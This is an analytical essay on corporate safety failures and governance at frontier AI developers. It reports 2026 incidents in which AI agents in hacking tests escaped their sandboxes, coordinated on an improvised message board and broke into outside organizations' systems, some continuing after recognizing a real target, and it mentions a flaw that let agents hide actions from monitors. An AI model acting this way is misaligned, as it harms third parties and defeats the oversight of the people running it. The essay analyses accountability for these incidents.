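The objection still has some force. A company that fears prosecution may discourage its staff from writing things down, and this fear has made offshore operators in the Gulf of Mexico reluctant to share information about near misses. Directors who face prison for what they knew may arrange to know less, a danger that already exists with executive failure. Much depends on what triggers the penalty, because a company punished for every hazard it records will record fewer. If the penalty is mainly for hiding a hazard or failing to fix one, a written record of prompt action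 becomes the company's best defence. Tombs's proposal to lodge workers' complaints with HSE would help, because the evidence would exist even if the company discouraged its own paperwork.

There is good evidence that outside enforcement can reduce injuries. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the regulator chose the workplaces at random, better management cannot easily explain the difference. Employers might have hidden some injuries after an inspection, but minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and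 hiding only those would not have reduced the cost so much.

These inspections combined advice with the threat of a penalty, so the results are compatible with both incompetent and calculating firms. A later study by Johnson, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, comes closer to isolating deterrence. In 2009 OSHA, the American regulator, began issuing press releases naming workplaces whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above that amount with those just below it. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. No inspector had visited these employers to explain what they were doing wrong, so most of them must already have known how to do better.

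Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their own workers would respond to bad publicity. If so, Tombs was right to connect enforcement with workers' power, because a press release will worry an employer much less if workers cannot complain, organize or leave. Neither study tested penalties on directors, and both measured mostly ordinary injuries, so they provide little evidence about whether the threat of prison would have changed decisions in Occidental's boardroom.

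## Whether commercial pressure at frontier AI developers fits the executive-failure pattern

Perrow developed the idea of executive failure years before companies began selling powerful AI, but his questions apply equally to *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between July and September 2026, four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The models were working as *agents*, able to run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one.

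These incidents did far less harm than Bhopal or Texas City, but they led to published timelines, a parliamentary hearing and one partly independent investigation. These provide some evidence of what people at the companies knew and when.

### The money at stake

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the filing for its planned share sale in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from an amended version that revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47 per cent more than in the second. The company had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has to keep growing to meet this commitment, though it is less alarming than it looks because some of the contracts last a long time and revenue has been growing very fast.

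One of Anthropic's computing agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of what Anthropic took in each month over the summer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. If Anthropic holds back a model, it loses sales but still has to pay for the computers.

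Anthropic is not short of money, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He attributes its net loss of about $80 billion for those months to accounting, saying that its rising share value forced it to revalue notes it had issued. The company therefore has less in common with an airline that cannot afford maintenance than with the metal mines that became more dangerous when ore prices rose, because a delay costs more when business is good.

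The filing left the price and size of the share sale blank. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* mentions a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, but that figure comes from media reports and Anthropic has not confirmed it. New shareholders would have little power to demand haste, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The founders can therefore more plausibly blame their rivals than their investors for the pressure they are under. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless its models start helping to build better ones.

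Anthropic openly tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warns that the damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times. Much of the loss would then fall on other people, which is what Perrow meant by the socialization of risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

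Knowledge of this kind is too general to answer Perrow's first question. If knowing that AI might end the world were enough, almost any accident at Anthropic would count as an executive failure. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, whatever its leaders privately expect. A more useful question is what those leaders knew about a particular hazard, such as agents getting out of their tests. The financial evidence comes from Anthropic, but the most serious incident happened at OpenAI, so the pressure alone cannot explain it.

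### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, measures how well its models can hack by giving them exercises in a *sandbox*, a set of computers meant to be sealed off from everything else. It switches off some of the usual safeguards for these tests. In July 2026, agents in one test got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for anything that would help them pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

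OpenAI's staff had already seen some of this behaviour. According to the company's technical report, an internal team first noticed it in late May, when one agent used a message board and others reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test, saw that agents were using a software service to exchange messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

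OpenAI wrote in this report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

The intrusion can reasonably be called a normal accident. OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The agents rarely gave up, passed ideas to one another, and combined previously unknown software flaws. Someone who examined the tasks, the software and the agents separately might well have missed how they would interact.

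But a normal accident happens despite serious efforts at safety, and OpenAI had left out an important safeguard. It already had software that read its agents' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. It later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The test was also loosely coupled. At Three Mile Island, all four failures occurred within thirteen seconds, whereas these agents were on the internet for about three days before they got into Hugging Face. Anyone who had noticed during that time could have shut the test down.

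Ordinary mismanagement explains more. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realize why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June. The warning about the relief valve got lost at Babcock & Wilcox in much the same way.

The intrusion was an executive failure only if someone senior knew that agents were escaping and kept the tests going anyway. OpenAI's statement covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents, so it does not show what the chief executive and heads of research knew. It is also unclear who approved the restart and whether a release date depended on it. OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a long stop might have delayed a product, but most of the damage came from a research model it never intended to release.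 The intrusion was an organizational failure, made worse by surprising interactions. We cannot tell from public evidence whether it was also an executive failure.

METR's investigation does not settle whether OpenAI fits the executive-failure pattern, because the incidents in training and OpenAI's own response were outside its scope. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged that it worried the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions, which are about how the agents behaved. Its case differs from that of the marine investigators Tasca studied, who left out facts that counted against shipowners,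 because METR agreed not to look for such facts about OpenAI's managers.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. The causes described in that article, such as training that rewarded bad behaviour, also concern the model, so somebody would still have to ask who restarted the tests, and prosecutors might. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Perrow thought court cases were the most likely source of evidence about executives.

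### Tests that a contractor ran

OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, the earliest in April. Irregular, a security contractor, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. The models mostly assumed that the real companies were part of the exercise, although one carried on after recognizing that its target was real.

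By Anthropic's account, neither company knew about the open connection until the review, so Anthropic's leaders did not knowingly run this risk. Anthropic admitted that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped, since reading 1,000 of the records at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. But a targeted search found all six within a day once Anthropic had a reason to look, so the obstacle seems to have been a lack of attention rather than the effort required.

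Anthropic concluded that these incidents were closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the model's training, and said it had followed "a blameless postmortem culture", an approach James Reason would have approved of. Reviewers who avoid assigning blame are less likely to ask whether managers had set a pace that left nobody time to check the contractor's work, though there is no public sign that managers had done so. These three break-ins look like only an organizational failure. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Anthropic reported a fourth incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show when Anthropic's leaders learned of that incident or why they reported it.

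Irregular told the other developers about their own cases in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces Meta's case to a configuration error like Anthropic's. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password. Google said the model had stopped by itself each time, and that the company had not needed to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked.

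One contractor's mistake therefore affected several of the world's leading AI developers, which is the kind of common-mode failure Sagan warned about. It also resembles Perrow's complaint about chemical companies giving dangerous work to outside firms, except that here the mistake endangered strangers instead of the contractor's staff. A company that hires a contractor can still check its work. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made a similar point in a letter to Meta, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

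The break-ins at Meta and Google also look like organizational failures, but neither company has published enough to show what its leaders knew about the tests beforehand. Google knowingly stayed publicly silent afterwards, but this is hard to call an executive failure because it did tell the three companies. The silence mainly harmed outsiders trying to judge how often agents escape.

### The delay in telling Australia

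Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at its address for public tip-offs. Agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon. They rated the incident low-impact, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed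 by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and apologized, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

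This delay fits the pattern of executive failure better than any of the break-ins do. People at OpenAI knew about the breach and could have told Australia by email, and Kwon's explanation implies that somebody decided to wait. Complexity played no part in the delay. OpenAI also had something to gain from waiting, since it was already facing questions about the Hugging Face intrusion. It published its report on that intrusion on 26 August, about halfway between recording the Medicare breach and telling Australia.

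OpenAI may also have been slow to report the Medicare breach simply because it had so much to work through. It was searching about 50 petabytes of data and has now notified more than 100 organizations. An email to a public inbox looks more like the work of a busy security team than a decision by top executives. But OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the evidence linking the two. Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have worked out who was responsible, whereas Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered its breach.

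Somebody at OpenAI knowingly waited, but the public evidence does not show who, or whether any executive had read the August record. Internal messages from those four weeks probably would. The harm from waiting was apparently small, so even if executives were responsible, this would be a minor example of the executive failure Perrow described.

### How voluntary the disclosures were

Defenders can point out that these companies reported their own failures, whereas the operator of Davis-Besse gave its regulator false information. The dates support this defence more in some cases than in others.

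| Incident | Company knew | Told those affected | Became public | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face's own announcement on 16 July |
| Anthropic, three organizations | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta, one company | Late July | No date given | Early August | A report by The Information |
| Google, three companies | Late July | No date given | 18 September | A Wall Street Journal report |
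| OpenAI, Medicare | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI's review of past runs |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement quiet for long. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) only after another outlet had the story.

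Anthropic deserves more credit because the two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so it could probably have said nothing. OpenAI's late email to Australia was also voluntary in this sense. Executives determined to hide harm would have behaved differently in both cases. Still, by August reporters and state prosecutors were looking into OpenAI, which made a cover-up riskier than in the spring.

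### Pausing after harm

When federal officials described Millstone's problems to the board of Northeast Utilities, the board promised to do better and then approved further cuts. By contrast, within five days of discovering its role in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible. In August it paused part of the training of models it planned to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed a model called Astra. It said this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

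In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it fixed the flaws they found.

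These decisions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's executives put output ahead of everything else. But a pause after harm is weaker evidence of their priorities than restraint beforehand would have been. Stopping before an accident has only the benefit of preventing it, while stopping afterwards also reassures customers, regulators and prosecutors, so even an executive who cared only about money might do it. James Reason expected organizations to spend heavily on protection after an accident and then gradually return to their old habits, and it is too early to know whether OpenAI will.

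OpenAI's conduct offers a rough comparison. In early July its responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and the tests were running again two days later. After the Hugging Face intrusion became public, the pauses lasted for weeks. Publicity may have made continuing more damaging to the company, or OpenAI may have understood the danger much better by then. The public accounts do not show how much each factor mattered.

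The delay to Astra comes closer to restraint before harm. Astra was not one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of what Astra could do. But the delay came in the weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion. A clearer example would be a company giving up a profitable release because of a warning unknown to outsiders, in a year without a serious incident.

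The pauses are also consistent with ordinary incompetence. The September escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. In October the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

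Some of the spending is also less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI says its review of past runs costs more than $500,000 a day. For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day.

### Who could act on a warning

At Thiokol, engineers who understood the O-rings objected to the *Challenger* launch, and managers overruled them. Nothing like that has come to light at OpenAI. The team that saw agents on the internet in May did not get its observations to the people who later handled the outage, and in June the on-call staff themselves advised against stopping the test. Perrow's explanation of *Challenger* applies only if someone powerful heard a warning and rejected it. At OpenAI, the people who saw the signs either did not recognize them as a warning or could not get them to anyone who would. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which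 implies that the old rules were unclear.

By resigning, the Anthropic researcher drew attention to the danger but gave up any influence inside the company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, while President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposed new regulation. Unlike the researcher or Boisjoly, Amodei can order his own company to stop. But Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company and will not slow down unless the other developers do too.

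### A race that no single company controls

The usual argument for this position is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to less careful rivals and does little to reduce the danger. Pausing alone can be unprofitable even for a company that would have to pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose each of three developers has a 3 per cent chance this year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a pause would reduce that to 1 per cent. Pausing would save each developer $2 billion on average. A developer that paused alone would lose $3 billion, mostly because customers would leave, so it would not pause. If all three paused together, customers would have no less careful rival to switch to and each developer might lose only $500 million, so all three would gain by agreeing to pause.

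In a race like this, making companies pay for accidents, as Perrow wanted, would not be enough. They would also need an agreement or law that applied to all of them. The executives would know the risk they were taking, as in an executive failure, but replacing them would achieve little if their successors faced the same competition.

However, competition is a poor excuse for most of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI would hardly have fallen behind by running its existing monitoring software on its own hacking tests, or by emailing Australia in August. Anthropic could have checked whether its contractor's machines were connected to the internet. Competition may have left people too busy to think of these things, but showing that would take internal company evidence, such as staffing levels, test schedules and messages about deadlines.

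Competition better explains how quickly companies train and release new models, but even there, executives add to the pressure themselves. Anthropic's founders knowingly promised to spend $895.4 billion. They may be right that they would have lost to their rivals if they had promised less, but the promise will make pausing more expensive the next time somebody warns them of a danger.

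## Who can stop a release inside a commercial AI developer

Someone at Anthropic will eventually have to decide whether to hold back a model while the company keeps paying for its computers. Perrow's critique suggests asking whether a rule for such decisions changes who decides or who bears the loss if the decision is wrong. A rule that does neither only helps the same managers do their jobs better. That can still be worthwhile, since most of the break-ins of 2026 look like bad management. But it would have achieved little at Millstone, where the managers were doing what their executives wanted.

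### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models, is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees the Group and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. When the Group's directors deal with safety and security, they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured these terms when the company reorganized in 2025.

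This passes the test on paper, because people other than the company's managers can make the decision, but the separation is weaker in practice. Transformer notes that the two boards were nearly identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman, who is one of them. A director who sits on both boards may have to overrule a decision they have just made. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the Group's shares in the reorganization, so its charitable budget depends on the success of the company it is supposed to restrain.

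The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, in an 80,000 Hours interview about OpenAI, worried that the committee might lack the nerve to use its power when the company and investors such as Microsoft put pressure on it. The committee had four members at the time, all volunteer directors.

It is also unclear how secure the directors' jobs are. Jennings said the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint and remove the Group's directors. But Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition critical of the reorganization, says that only the right to appoint them is exclusive. If somebody else can also remove directors, a director who blocks a profitable release could lose the seat even with the Foundation's support. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) was still sceptical, saying that the safety committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

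Formal power has failed at OpenAI before. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, later joined the safety committee. The dispute was not about a particular release, and the employees may simply have thought the directors were wrong. But many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, and the directors could not counter the threat of a mass departure.

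The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and the safety committee. He will attend the Group's board only as an observer without a vote, which makes the two boards a little less alike. The committee's power to stop a release will really be tested if it refuses one that the company's managers want.

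### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's rules are meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company. The trustees cannot halt a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says they also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. They can, however, elect and remove directors, who could halt a release or dismiss the chief executive.

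The trust gained this power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that by October 2026 the trust was entitled to elect four of seven. But one of those four seats was vacant, so if the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie.

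Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and changed these arrangements. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains the exception. The trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders elect three more. The founders hold a majority of the votes among those other shareholders. The trust also nominates a seventh director, who could break a tie, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

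If the trustees considered a new model too dangerous to release and Anthropic's managers disagreed, the trustees could replace their own three directors with people who would vote to wait. If the founders' three directors voted to release the model, the seventh director would decide, and the trustees could not remove that director without the committee's agreement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, concludes that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Replacing directors would also be slow, while a company can release a finished model in an afternoon.

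The founders can also abolish the trust, though NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could together neutralize the trustees' powers. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust.

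Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust, because one founder who sided with the trustees could save it. On other questions, a simple majority of the founders can probably decide how to cast their special share, since Financial Express says each continuing founder has one vote. Under an earlier arrangement, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The new rule therefore protects the trust better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

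The people with the power to abolish the trust would also lose the most if it delayed a model. NPR reports that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If a delay reduced the share price by 10 per cent, each founder would lose over $2 billion on paper and the average employee about $4.4 million, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their motive to avoid a delay but does not remove it.

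Outside investors have few formal powers. Anthropic's founders can outvote the public shareholders on most matters, and its strategic partners mainly hold shares without votes. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and three other technology companies as buyers in a separate $26 billion share sale. Several sell chips or computing, so they also benefit when Anthropic trains more models. Even without votes, all of these investors can respond to a delay by selling their shares and pushing down the price.

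Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated mission. This lets them turn down money for the public's sake. Under ordinary company law, Gadinis argues, Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he would run the service badly. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough holdings sue a company for striking the wrong balance. If one of Anthropic's agents caused a hospital to lose its records, the hospital might win compensation, but it could not use this duty to make the directors delay the next model.

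### Safety frameworks that their authors can rewrite

Both companies also publish a *safety framework*, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. In its first, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

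OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a narrower exception. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that holding back a dangerous capability does less good once people can get it elsewhere.

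Both arguments have some merit, since a company that lost customers by pausing alone would probably lose influence over safety too. But the companies themselves judge whether the conditions apply. Anthropic's executives assess how large their lead is, and OpenAI's assess whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Both companies have a commercial reason to reach the conclusion that permits a release.

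OpenAI's exception could also lower standards across the industry. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 90. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards worth 50, OpenAI could lower its own to 55 and still claim to be more protective. A third developer with a similar policy could then cite both companies to justify lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk is meant to prevent this, but nobody outside the company has to agree that it has kept the promise.

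A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to rewrite the promise. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the board had to consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes but did not need its consent. If the trustees could veto changes, executives could no longer get out of a promise by rewording it.

On the day of the share sale, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger than the February policy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, in which Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Amodei may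 well be sincere, but shareholders and trustees cannot hold his successor to a promise he made in a speech.

### Remedies that change who decides

Most proposed remedies concern what people know about a model. Fewer change who can stop it or who pays if it does harm.

| Measure | Does it change who decides? | Does it change who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No | Slightly, through publicity |
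| Safety cases | Only if an outsider must accept them | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes, for employees who speak up |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Only if they can block a release | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Only if a bad audit blocks a release | Only if a bad audit brings a penalty |
| California's 2025 law | No | Slightly, through fines of up to $1 million |
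| EU's AI Act | Yes, for sales in the EU | Yes, through fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover |

Safety cases constrained offshore operators because the Health and Safety Executive had to accept them before a platform could operate. AI developers write similar documents about their models, but if no outside body has to accept them, the documents mainly help managers organize their own thinking.

Whistleblower protection makes it less risky for employees to object, but it does not let them stop a release, just as it would not have given Thiokol's engineers a vote on the *Challenger* launch. It is most useful when somebody outside the company can act on what the employee reports.

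Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could notice things that a visiting investigator would miss, such as a test that managers restarted too soon. Their influence will depend on whether they can publish without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them. METR's investigation of OpenAI left out management's response by agreement, and an embedded evaluator could easily face similar limits.

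The White House accord is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Illinois will legally require audits from 2028, which at least prevents a company from cancelling them when they become inconvenient. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

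California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state can therefore punish a company for violating its own framework, but the company writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

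The EU's AI Act is the only measure in the table that clearly passes both parts of the test. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

Developers have supported some regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's law before it passed, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Executives who want to be careful may need a law to stop their rivals from undercutting them. A more suspicious reading is that developers favour rules that require little change from them. Anthropic said that California's law would formalize practices it already followed, and a national law could replace stricter state laws.

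Both readings can be true, since a company can want a safer industry and also prefer rules that suit it. It would give better evidence of its priorities by supporting a measure that takes a power away from its executives, such as the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

### Comparing a fine with the revenue from a release

The largest possible fine, three per cent of a year's revenue, is about eleven days' revenue. Suppose a developer can release a model now, in breach of the rules, or spend 60 days on more tests. If it would earn a fifth less in those 60 days without the new model, the delay would cost twelve days' revenue, slightly more than the fine. This assumes that its revenue is otherwise steady and that customers return once the model appears.

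The company might also escape the fine. If it had a one in four chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be less than three days' revenue. An executive who considered only these figures would release the model.

Lost revenue overstates the cost of waiting, because a company with fewer customers spends less on serving them. If half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the delay would cost six days' revenue. The certainty of the maximum fine would then be enough to make the company wait, but a one in four chance of it would not. The chance would have to be above 55 per cent. But waiting would cost more if some customers left for good.

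Fast growth makes the fine even smaller relative to current revenue, because the EU bases the limit on turnover in the previous financial year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's combined revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 as $5 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not have exceeded $150 million, less than the company earned on an average day that summer.

The limit on fines will rise in 2027. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the largest possible fine will be about $1.5 billion, or roughly eight days' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

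As in the earlier illustration of the safety upgrade, a penalty on the company may hardly affect the executives who make the decision. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, so their share of a $1.5 billion fine would be about $150 million, or 0.1 per cent of what their stakes were worth at the sale price.

The EU's power to remove a model from the market is therefore a more serious threat than its fines, because a company could lose its European sales of that model for as long as the order lasted. Lawsuits could also matter more than the fines, because the 3 per cent limit does not apply to damages. Moran says advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. The groups may lose, but the case could still force the companies to produce internal documents.

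### Objections to outside control

Outsiders usually know less about a model than the people who built it. NRC inspectors had the same problem at Millstone, and AI changes much faster than nuclear plants do. A badly informed overseer could also hold back a useful model, such as one that finds security flaws before criminals do.

But when an overseer can delay a release, the company has to show that its model is safe enough, and the overseer only has to judge the evidence rather than prove that the model is dangerous. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. Outsiders can also hire experts. Christiano knows more about AI safety than most company directors do, so how much a committee knows depends partly on whom it appoints and what it is allowed to see.

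Restraining one company may also let another take the lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, whom Ortutay interviewed, wondered whether American developers would reconsider their safeguards as they faced more competition from Chinese models that people can freely download. No trust or committee inside a single company can solve this problem. A law can solve it only among developers, including foreign ones, that sell where the law applies. The risk of losing the lead is a much stronger objection to a year-long pause than to a few weeks of testing, which would rarely decide who leads the industry.

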